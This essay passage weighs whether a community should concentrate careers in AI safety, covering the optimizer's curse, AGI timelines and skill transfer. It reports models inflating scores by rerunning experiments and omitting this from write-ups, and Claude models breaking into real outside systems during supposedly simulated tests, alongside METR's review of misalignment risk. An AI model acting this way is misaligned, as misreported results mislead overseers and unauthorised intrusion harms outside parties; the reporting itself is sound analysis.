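In the article that sets out its ideal split, 80,000 Hours suggests as a very rough rule that a community should put 5–30% of its resources into gaining information, through research or by testing new approaches. With 3,000 dedicated members, that would mean 150 to 900 people, and 80,000 Hours guesses that the real number was lower. It wants small numbers of people spread across many niche and poorly understood areas, and excludes well-understood work such as handing out malaria nets. So this argument gives Nora, the young doctor from the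 earlier examples, very little reason to take the malaria job, and would give her a better reason to try something that hardly anyone in the community has attempted.

Working in several causes can also teach people about their own judgement. Karnofsky expected many of Open Philanthropy's grants to fail, and he thought failure was more likely than success in some causes, including AI risk. A funder who backs one such cause could fail despite choosing well, or look brilliant after one lucky grant. If a funder backed ten very different causes and none succeeded, that would be some evidence of a mistake.

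### The optimizer's curse

People who estimate the value of several options and choose the highest should expect that option to turn out worse than they estimated. Smith and Winkler showed in *The optimizer's curse* (2006) that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

Suppose ten causes are all worth exactly 1, and the estimates of their worth have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.77, so whoever picks that cause will expect 77% more good than they will get.

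The optimizer's curse shrinks when the options really differ. *Optimizer's curse*, a forum reference page, reproduces the original illustration of three options that are all worth zero, with estimation errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. If the true values are one unit apart, the disappointment (the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its true value) averages 0.54, and the winner is the best option 73% of the time. At three units apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error in the original paper had put the disappointment at one unit apart at 0.22. The curse hardly matters if AI safety's lead over other causes is large compared with the errors in the estimates, but those errors are probably very large.

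Diversification doesn't follow from the curse, although some members of the community think it follows "trivially" because the favourite is likely to be the cause with the biggest error. In the example with ten equal causes, the favourite is badly overestimated, but moving people to any of the others would gain nothing.

If the causes differ, spreading out can reduce the good done. Suppose their true values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the same standard deviation as the errors. Backing the cause with the highest estimate does 1.54 units of good per person on average, dividing people equally between the top three does 1.38, and dividing them between all ten does 1. The highest estimate averages about 2.09, so that cause's supporters will be disappointed, but they have still made the best choice available.

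The direct remedy is to shrink the estimates. With Smith and Winkler's method,

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess

α = 1 / [1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²]

The prior guess is what someone would have expected before looking at the evidence for that option. If every estimate is equally reliable and has the same prior, shrinking lowers them all without changing their order, so people should choose the same cause but expect less from it.

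The order can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), titotal simulated a choice between 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were well-evidenced, with errors of 50 lives, and half were speculative, with errors of 200. The charity with the top estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the top estimate. Shrinking the estimates worked better still, with an α of 0.8 for the well-evidenced charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. This picked a well-evidenced charity 90% of the time and was right about 75% of the time.

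A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worried that the curse affects the community, because the value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people. Suppose the estimates are 8 for AI and 3 for global health, with a prior guess of 1 for both. Using titotal's values of α, AI drops to 2.4 and global health to 2.6. With linear returns, the whole community should then move from AI to global health, and it would be no more diversified than before. With logarithmic returns, AI's share would drop from 73% to 48%. So the curse can change how far people should spread out, but only diminishing returns give them a reason to do so.

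It is hard to know how much to shrink an estimate of AI risk. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reduced this bias in product experiments at Meta, where past experiments show how widely real effects vary. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, averted or otherwise. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is also about the prior guess, since someone who starts from "most predicted disasters don't happen" will shrink the estimate towards a very different number from someone who starts from "new species tend to displace old ones".

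*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the right correction also depends on its purpose. An adviser who wants to predict how much good AI safety work will do may need a large correction, while one who only wants to know whether it beats the alternatives may need none. titotal warns that a badly chosen correction can add more error than it removes.

### Keeping other causes alive

If the community left a cause completely, it might later want to return. Karnofsky thought it very possible that within ten years some worldview other than his current favourite would look much stronger, and he wanted staff already working in that worldview's causes so that the funder could expand quickly. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that expertise and connections take time to build, and that a newcomer can take several years to become a trusted and fully informed member of the community.

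Suppose 50 specialists stay in another cause for ten years, and each does 0.5 units of good a year less than they would have done in AI, for a total loss of 250 units. In year ten, the community discovers that 500 of its members should move to the specialists' cause, where each, once trained, would do 1 unit a year more than elsewhere. If the specialists stayed, they can start training people immediately. If they left, the community needs five years to rebuild the expertise first, and loses 500 × 5 = 2,500 units. Keeping the specialists is therefore worthwhile if the chance of needing them is above 10%.

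The result in this example depends mostly on the five-year delay. If rebuilding took six months, the chance would have to be 100%. Members of the community also do not need to preserve skills that other people already maintain, such as running malaria programmes.

A few people may be enough to keep grantmaking expertise in a cause at low cost, though they wouldn't maintain a research field or a network of charities. In Karnofsky's experience as a funder, most of the benefit came from having one full-time person on a cause and one to three others who knew it well enough to give useful feedback. The same people could also act as scouts, so the community wouldn't have to pay for scouting separately.

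### When everyone makes the same error

Independent errors would be enough to spread the community out. Suppose 1,000 people choose between the ten equal causes, each using their own estimates, with independent errors. Everyone is too optimistic about their favourite, but favourites differ, so about 100 people end up in each cause. If they all rely on one shared set of estimates, all 1,000 choose the same cause. If, as Karnofsky guesses, ten times the resources do twice the good, the group with independent estimates does five times as much good in total as the group with shared ones. The causes are equally good, so the whole loss comes from crowding.

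Spreading people across ten AI safety projects would reduce crowding but leave the shared error in place. If that error inflates the estimated value of all ten by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change, so people can still pick the best one. titotal notes that correlated errors weaken the optimizer's curse for this reason, and that a correction that ignores the correlation is too large. But every AI project is still overrated when people compare AI with other causes.

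Diminishing returns are still a reason to spread out, but they don't correct a bad estimate of p, the probability that the shared assessment is right. Suppose the community puts p at 60% and follows the logarithmic rule by putting 86% of its people in AI. If the evidence supports 20%, the misallocation does as much damage as losing 11% of the workforce. If the evidence supports 5%, it does as much damage as losing half. A community that divides its people carefully can therefore still do very badly when everyone has taken p from the same source.

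Information becomes more valuable when people share an error, because one discovery can lead all of them to correct it. If p is 0.2 and returns are linear, everyone works on AI and does 2 units of good each in expectation. Learning for certain whether the assessment is right would raise the expected good to 2.8 units each, since they could all switch if it was wrong. But it is hard to find someone to make the discovery. Scouts who learned about AI from the same few writers may explain away evidence against the assessment, and a success in animal welfare is very little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Karnofsky recognised a version of this problem at Open Philanthropy. Its staff brought common elements of reasoning to its different causes, so he expected to learn only a limited amount from comparing the results.

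A shared error also means that everyone wants to leave at the same time. Suppose each of the 50 specialists can train two people a year. If 500 members changed their minds one by one over ten years, the specialists could train all of them as they arrived. If all 500 arrive in the same year, the last group finishes training after five years, and people wait an average of two years for a place, which loses 1,000 units in total. Avoiding the queue would take 250 specialists, instead of the 25 needed when members arrive gradually.

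## How the shared assessment of AI risk could be wrong

So far the shared assessment has been simply right or wrong, with a probability p of being right. In fact it combines four claims:

- Size: without extra safety work, there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.
- Timing: AGI will arrive soon enough for today's work to apply to it, but late enough for people now entering the field to help.
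- Tractability: the work that specialists do makes the catastrophe less likely.
- Need for people: companies, governments and AI systems wouldn't do the same work equally well without them.

The good done by one more specialist is roughly the product of the four. If the risk is a tenth as large as members think and the other claims hold, AI safety's weight in the previous section's example drops from 10 to 1, the same as the other cause's. If companies would have done all the work anyway, the weight drops to zero, however large the risk is.

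### What leaders in the field believe

Fifty-nine respondents agreed to publicly share their answers to a February 2026 survey of people due to attend a summit for leaders in reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss).

| Question | Lowest | Middle half | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 5% | 14–50% | 25% | 34% | 95% |
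| Year by which AGI is as likely as not | 2027 | 2031–2036 | 2033 | 2034 | 2045 |

AGI here means AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. About 22% of respondents saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and 73% saw at least a 50% chance by 2035.

Respondents disagree a lot about how large the risk is. Other things being equal, someone who puts it at 5% should value safety work a fifth as highly as the median respondent does, and someone who puts it at 95% almost four times as highly. Nine respondents chose 70% or more, but nobody whose answers are public went below 5%.

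That is partly because of who was there. One critic wrote on the community's forum that the organisers had selected heavily for agreement with one cluster of views, which represents perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Someone from the survey's side replied that the point about selection was fair for an event on existential risk, but noted that the answers varied widely. Even organisers who didn't select for agreement would face a filter, because someone who expects AGI in 2080 is unlikely to have become a leader in AI safety.

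Outsiders give a much wider range of answers. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that almost 3,000 AI researchers, surveyed in 2023, gave even odds that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. In a forecasting tournament that included experts and people with strong forecasting records, estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ran from less than one in a million to 37%, even with the highest and lowest 5% excluded. The survey is now three years old, and "every job" is a stricter test than 90% of them, so the gap between the researchers' 2047 and the leaders' 2033 probably overstates the real disagreement, but most of the gap would be hard to explain without selection.

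The leaders also disagreed about who the field needs. In their memos for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that talent is scarcer than money. Yet when respondents could pick up to three areas that most deserved significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top. One respondent wanted more experienced people who could start organisations, and thought most existing fellowships serve as internship programmes for the AI companies.

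### Six scenarios

The four claims can fail in different ways, and each way affects different people.

| Scenario | What a specialist's past work would have been worth | When the error would show | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls short of AGI | Little, apart from making weaker systems safer | After two or three years of flat results | Nearly everyone in the field |
| AGI comes much later than expected | Little for work on today's models, more for laws, institutions and theory that last | Over a decade or more | People who planned for early dates |
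| AGI comes before people in training can contribute | As much as expected, or more, if the work was finished | Possibly within months | Students, long-term researchers and policy staff working on slow reforms |
| Ordinary engineering keeps AI safe | Little more than engineers would have achieved anyway | Perhaps never | Researchers who study AI systems that might seek power |
| The danger is real but the work doesn't reduce it | Nothing, when people needed it most | When companies ignore a clear warning, or after a disaster | Everyone who needs companies or governments to act on their results |
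| Governments and companies take the work over | A lot for early work, little for work that duplicates theirs | Within a year or so, from budgets and job advertisements | People still in training |

### A stall or a long delay

The best-known argument that the community expects too much too soon is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Developers have to turn a new method into a reliable product, and organisations then have to change how they work before they gain much from it. Faster progress in the laboratory doesn't remove either delay.

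Their newsletter later published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes two case studies in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a related test by the research group Epoch AI. Two leading models each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, which let chance inflate their scores, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Newer models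 that seemed to remember the human paper did better but still didn't match the human method.

This makes it less likely that companies can hand over all of their research to AI in the next few months. It is only weak evidence of a stall, because it measures AI's current abilities, not how fast they are improving, and Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that METR's time horizon for the best model rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Those results were uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the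 harder coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

Some researchers expect a stall. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* mentions a growing number who see language models as a dead end and want new designs. They could be right about what AGI requires, but a stall in the next year or two now looks unlikely.

A long delay is easier to believe, especially under the summit's definition. Several respondents noted that more than 10% of jobs need something like a human body, so AGI in that sense requires good robots. AI can't yet do all ordinary office work either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff by the standards Epoch applies to people, and the best two scored 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that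 none of six models, including newer ones, met the employee standard. AI could therefore automate most AI research in 2028 and most jobs in 2040. Someone who fears AI systems that outwit their developers should care about the first date, and their work would still have a point even if the second were very late.

If AGI is far away, a shared error about timing could outlast a good part of a career, because even seven years of waiting would leave someone far from sure that the forecast was wrong. The median survey respondent gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and 50% by 2033. Suppose Nora, the young doctor in earlier examples, thinks it equally likely that this forecast is right or that AGI is many decades off. If there is no AGI by the end of 2030, her confidence in the forecast should drop from 50% to 43%, and if there is still none by the end of 2033, to 33%. A bolder forecast is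 easier to test. If someone gave a 60% chance to a milestone in 2027 and it didn't happen, the same calculation would take Nora's confidence in that forecast from 50% to 29% in a single year.

### An early arrival

The evidence for an early arrival got much stronger in November. METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

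Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply for the researchers themselves:

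1. AI improves through more computing power and through better algorithms. If computing power isn't growing any faster, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up. (If algorithms had accounted for half of earlier progress, the figure would be 3.)
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
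3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. That takes it to perhaps 10 times today.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, and the second step relies on a very simple model. But if her figure is even roughly right, AI is helping researchers much more than the doubling suggests. The result from Epoch AI doesn't contradict this, since an AI system that rarely has a good idea can still write the code and run the experiments to test a person's ideas.

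The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing humans within that year, have revised their views repeatedly. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.)

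In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the team's dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and described "huge weaknesses" in their original method. The method extrapolated METR's time horizons, though nobody knew which horizon, if any, would amount to an automated coder. On 10 November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. A company would then prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

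The effect on careers depends on how far along people are. Suppose safety work loses 15% of its value for each year that passes before AGI, because the models it studied become obsolete. One person is already in a safety job at the end of 2026, and another has three years of training left. Counting in years of fully up-to-date work, they contribute:

| AGI arrives at the end of | Person already in the job | Person with three years of training left | Part of the first person's total done before 2034 |
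|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 2033 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 2045 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |

If AGI arrives early, the person already in the job loses more than half of their expected contribution, and the trainee loses all of it. A late arrival doesn't hurt either of them if they stay in the field, but it does hurt someone who exhausts themselves, spends all their savings or gives up other plans to work as hard as possible until 2033, because most of that work will be out of date when AGI arrives. Theory and institutions probably lose value more slowly than 15% a year, so a long-term researcher gains from a delay but may have nothing ready if AGI arrives in 2028. Early arrival is a similar problem for policy staff when a law takes several years to pass and enforce.

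A fellowship of a few months exposes people to less of this risk than a doctorate does. Even if the 2027 date is uncertain, a person starting a five-year degree today is betting against the forecast in *AI 2027*.

### When ordinary engineering is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that controlling AI will take a breakthrough. They expect companies to use methods that already protect other technology, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access. They add that attempts to stop powerful AI from spreading could concentrate power and make society more fragile. If they are right, some AI policy work has been harmful as well as unnecessary.

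Today's systems give this view some support. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) as low, up from very low previously. METR's best guess in October was that "low" was correct.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

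If METR is right that the risk is low because capabilities are limited, the October review is little evidence about the risk from more capable models, and it hardly makes the ordinary-engineering scenario more likely. The November finding that capabilities are improving faster means any reassurance will not last as long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) already considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four smaller failures, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations, after a setup error left them connected to the internet. A defender of ordinary engineering could fairly reply that this was a routine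 error that could be fixed in the usual way.

Even if powerful AI arrives and nothing terrible happens, it may never be clear whether the shared assessment of the risk was right. Specialists will say their methods worked, and sceptics will say the danger was small. Both could be partly right, because methods that specialists invent tend to become ordinary engineering once companies adopt them. If a specialist's work made a technique standard two years sooner, that work was useful, but it would be hard to tell how useful.

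This error wouldn't affect everyone in the field. People who study whether models seek power would have spent their careers on a problem that product teams could have handled. Someone who works on preventing a dictator from using AI would still be doing useful work, since a perfectly obedient system might make that danger worse. At the summit, 73% of respondents wanted more resources for the risk of a takeover by people using AI, so some of the leaders' concern would remain even if AI systems turned out to do as they are told.

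### Work that doesn't reduce the danger

Specialists can publish excellent research that no company acts on. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through a critic's complaints about Anthropic, which many in the community regard as the most safety-conscious leading developer. One complaint is that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned its promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility and lists steps the company has taken at a commercial cost, such as delaying a model and strictly filtering biological information.

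Both lists are accurate, but neither shows what would happen if safety required large sacrifices. There may soon be a better test. According to Cotra, Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, and she reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. If a company crosses a threshold that specialists spent years arguing for and carries on much as before, that would be strong evidence that this kind of work has little effect, though a real change in the company's plans would be evidence that the work does matter.

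Some work, such as METR's, has clearly achieved something. METR had access to internal data that outsiders had not seen before, and its findings changed what many people believe. But better information reduces the danger only if somebody uses it. If companies or governments don't act, everyone whose work depends on them would fail together, like the three projects in the earlier example. People may also discover the error too late to switch to other work.

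### When others take the work over

If governments and companies decided to do all of this themselves, the people who had argued for it would have succeeded, but those still preparing to help would be disappointed. An earlier rough model assumed that the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the size of the field. Under that assumption, if AI safety grew from 3,000 to 30,000 people, a newcomer's work would be worth a tenth as much. Experienced specialists might gain, because large new teams need leaders.

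*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily. Calling for rules falls far short of establishing a large public workforce, and for now it probably creates more jobs for policy specialists than it removes.

AI agents are a more likely source of competition. OpenAI's agents succeed almost half the time on tasks about as long as those a supervisor might give a junior researcher. If agents get much better at these tasks, a safety team may prefer more computing power to another graduate, even while it struggles to find experienced people. Summit attendees disagreed about whether automated safety research is a real plan or only a hope. Epoch AI's findings are a reason for doubt, since assistants that exaggerate their results are poorly suited to safety research.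 The findings are also a reason to employ people who can check the work, which takes more experience than running experiments.

### How one mistake affects several claims

A wrong view of how fast AI will progress usually affects how much safety work achieves, as well as its timing. If progress is faster than expected, governments have less time to pass laws, and researchers have less time to study each model before the next one replaces it. There are then fewer years in which to work, and each year's work reduces the danger by less. If progress is slower than expected, some of today's methods will apply to systems that nobody uses any more.

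Suppose members have an even chance of being right about the speed of progress. If they are right, timing and tractability both have their full value of 1. If they are wrong, each drops to 0.2. Someone who estimates the two separately will give each an average of 0.6 and multiply them to get 0.36. But the two are always high together or low together, so the correct expected value is the average of 1 × 1 = 1 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is 0.52.

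The link therefore makes the career look better to a risk-neutral person, but it also makes a near-total failure more likely. If timing and tractability were independent, there would be a 25% chance that both were low. With the link, the chance is 50%, and everyone who relied on the same view of progress shares that risk.

If AGI arrives earlier than expected, a higher risk of catastrophe can partly offset the impact people lose by having less time to work. In the leaders' survey, people who expected AGI sooner tended to see a higher risk, though the correlation was weak, at −0.25. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if AGI arrives in 2028 and 25% if it arrives in 2033. The person already in a safety job then does 1.9 × 0.5, or about 0.9 units of good, in the early case and about 1.1 in the later one. Being wrong by five years reduces their impact by less than a fifth, but the trainee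 still loses all of theirs.

The November forecasts show how quickly a view of progress can spread. METR published its assessment on 5 November, Cotra responded the next day and the *AI 2027* team had revised its forecast by the 10th. Many forum users deferred to Cotra in the 2022 survey, and her post thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland of the *AI 2027* team for comments. Cotra and the team, who talk to each other, were both interpreting METR's assessment, most of which is redacted. Someone who read all three might mistake one piece of evidence for three separate reasons to expect AGI soon.

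The conclusion may still be right. Figures from another company, OpenAI, also show AI doing more of the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised only that others were surprised, since people inside the companies had been saying much the same thing for some time. He also notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that a well-known forecaster had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's estimate is right, many informed people updated too slowly and were wrong in the same direction.

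When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus in 2025, it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the likely path of AI. A specific list of signs would help most if it separated the four claims, because a year without a superhuman AI researcher would be evidence about timing but not about whether companies act on safety research. The signs may also become less clear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so a shared mistake about the speed of progress could last longer before anyone notices.

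## How far AI safety skills transfer to other causes

Suppose people in AI safety notice a mistake in the shared assessment and want to work on something else. If most of what they have learned is useful elsewhere, the community loses a few years of their work, but otherwise they have to start again as beginners.

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker drew the standard distinction between general and specific human capital. General human capital is skill or knowledge that makes a worker more productive at many firms, such as knowing how to write clearly. Specific human capital, such as knowing how one company's inventory system works, makes a worker more productive mainly at the firm where they learned it. For altruists, a skill is general if it helps them do good in many causes and specific if it helps mainly in the cause where they learned it.

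Becker used the distinction between general and firm-specific training to explain who pays for training. A firm has little reason to pay for general training, because workers can take it to a rival. But donors who care about the total good done don't lose when a trainee takes useful skills to another cause. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, offered each fellow in summer 2026 a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. If some of that money also buys skills that biosecurity could use, donors get a partial hedge against being wrong about AI risk, at little extra cost.

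### What people can take with them

The order of this table, from most to least transferable, is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured it.

| Asset | What survives a change of cause | Where it would be most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Nearly everything | Anywhere, for example to pay for a year of retraining |
| Research management | Most of it, once the manager has learned the new subject | Biosecurity, or any growing research group |
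| Machine learning engineering | Nearly everything in industry, much less in a cause that employs few engineers | Software companies, some biosecurity work |
| Policy experience | Knowledge of how governments work, and some contacts | Biosecurity and other technology policy |
| Standing in the field | Some trust inside the community, little outside it | Organisations with the same funders |
| Narrow research knowledge | Very little | Other AI research |

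Industry is the easiest move for an engineer, but a good salary there doesn't show how much good the job does. Biosecurity is probably the best match for policy staff, though much of the field needs biologists. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Greg Lewis, who chose to work on biological risks partly because he had studied medicine. In global health, a former AI researcher could analyse trial data, but a bed net programme has a greater need for people who can run warehouses and clinics.

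Someone's work before AI may therefore matter more for switching causes than anything they learned in AI. Nora, the young doctor in earlier examples, could leave AI policy for malaria work fairly easily. But when MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 40% of respondents had no degree above a bachelor's, so many of them probably have no earlier profession to return to. One respondent thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

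MATS has put numbers on transfer in the opposite direction, from other fields into AI safety. When it scored technical applicants for summer 2026, it multiplied their research score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was distant. A biosecurity group that applied the 0.6 multiplier to a former AI researcher would discount their research experience by 40%. The multipliers are only somebody's judgement, and they leave out contacts and reputation, which may transfer even less.

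*The career and the community*, a forum post, argues that people often have influence because of their networks and credentials as much as their skills. In 2025 MATS asked alumni how the fellowship had helped them. The most common answer was research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, but a stronger résumé, professional contacts and a mentor's reference got 75 between them. A malaria charity, unlike an AI lab, probably won't recognise the mentor's name.

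### How much has to transfer

Suppose AI work does 10 units of good over a career if the shared assessment is right and none if it is wrong, while another specialism does 2 units either way. If the assessment is wrong, the AI worker switches and does a fraction t of those 2 units. With p as the probability that the assessment is right,

expected good from starting in AI = 10p + 2t(1 − p)

This is more than 2 when

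t > (1 − 5p) / (1 − p)

| Probability that the assessment is right | Fraction that must survive a switch for AI to win |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | Anything above 0 |

In this model, AI work is five times as good as the alternative if the assessment of AI risk is right. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who gives the assessment more than a 0.2 chance of being right, even if none of their skills would transfer to other causes. Transfer affects the choice only for people with more serious doubts. If AI work were only twice as good, the threshold would be 0.5, and transfer would matter to many more people.

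People can also easily overestimate t, because it has to cover more than skill. Suppose someone would be 80% as useful in the new cause, has an 80% chance of finding a suitable job, and has an 80% chance of being willing to leave AI. Multiplying these gives a t of 0.51, which is too low for someone who puts p at 0.1.

The model leaves out the time it takes to discover the mistake. If a quarter of the career has passed by then, the fraction that must transfer at p = 0.1 rises from 0.56 to 0.74. If 45% has passed, even perfect transfer isn't enough.

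It also assumes that people in the other specialism can't move into AI later. Suppose they can, and that once it becomes clear the assessment was right, a latecomer could still do 5 of the 10 units. At p = 0.2, starting in the other specialism is then worth 2.6 units, and starting in AI is better only if t is above about 0.38. But AI is improving so fast that latecomers might not have time to train.

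### Where former trainees work

The best evidence on real careers comes from training programmes, and most of it covers people who stay in AI safety. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. It says more than 200 of those who finished before 2025 are at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and RAND. Anthropic has hired over 35% of past fellows from its own programme to work full-time on AI safety.

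*Where do AI safety fellows go* also puts the share still in the field at about 80%, based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. Most of those still in the field worked for non-profits, and 11% of all the fellows had gone on to another fellowship. The 80% figure is preliminary and may well be too high. The profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and one commenter suspected that people who leave AI stop listing a fellowship that their new employers wouldn't recognise. If leavers were half as likely as stayers to list their fellowship, the true share would be about 67%.

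Much less is known about where people go when they leave AI safety. Five months after a MATS extension programme in spring 2024, MATS found that 61% of the scholars worked full-time on AI safety and 22% did some related work, which leaves 17% doing neither. In the larger alumni survey that year, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on AI alignment or control. Of the others, one was working on making AI more capable, and another was a postdoc researching unrelated topics who still thought about alignment in their spare time.

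A member of MATS's staff has since said that eight alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. Combined with the 80% figure, that would mean those who left safety are split evenly, with 10% of all alumni working on making AI more capable and 10% doing everything else. Nobody appears to have published how many moved to biosecurity, global health or animal welfare.

Even complete figures would describe people who left AI safety one at a time while the field was hiring. They could go back if the new job didn't work out, and they were probably the people with the best alternatives.

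Applicants rejected by AI safety training programmes might be a better guide to what similar people can do elsewhere. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places at MATS in summer 2026, and many of those turned down must have found different work. But when an evaluation specialist checked 17 such programmes this year, including MATS, none had published a follow-up of its rejected applicants.

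### Why a crowd has a harder time than one person

Someone who leaves AI safety when few others are leaving can look for a job that few people with the same skills want. If most of the field leaves in the same year, they will all compete for the same jobs. In the earlier example of 500 people moving into a cause with 50 specialists, the newcomers would have to wait for jobs as well as for training.

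Suppose other causes open 100 suitable jobs a year, and 1,000 people with 20 working years left leave AI safety at once. On average they wait five years for a job, a quarter of their remaining working time. If a person leaving alone would have a t of 0.7, the average t in this group falls to about 0.53. At p = 0.1, that drop makes AI the worse choice instead of the better one. The break-even model should therefore use the t for people leaving as a group, because a discovery that makes one person leave will probably make their colleagues leave too.

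Another field might run out of mentors for people leaving AI safety before it runs out of jobs for them. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows. At that ratio, 1,000 newcomers would need more than 800 mentors. Experienced people need less help than fellows, but even a tenth as many mentors could be most of a small field's senior staff. Even AI safety, which is well funded, trains junior researchers faster than it can find senior people to supervise them.

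People who left AI safety would also have similar skills. MATS scored technical applicants 50% on research skill, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills, and people who do well on the same formula tend to be good at the same things. A malaria charity might be glad to hire its first machine learning engineer but would have little work for a tenth.

### Reluctance to leave

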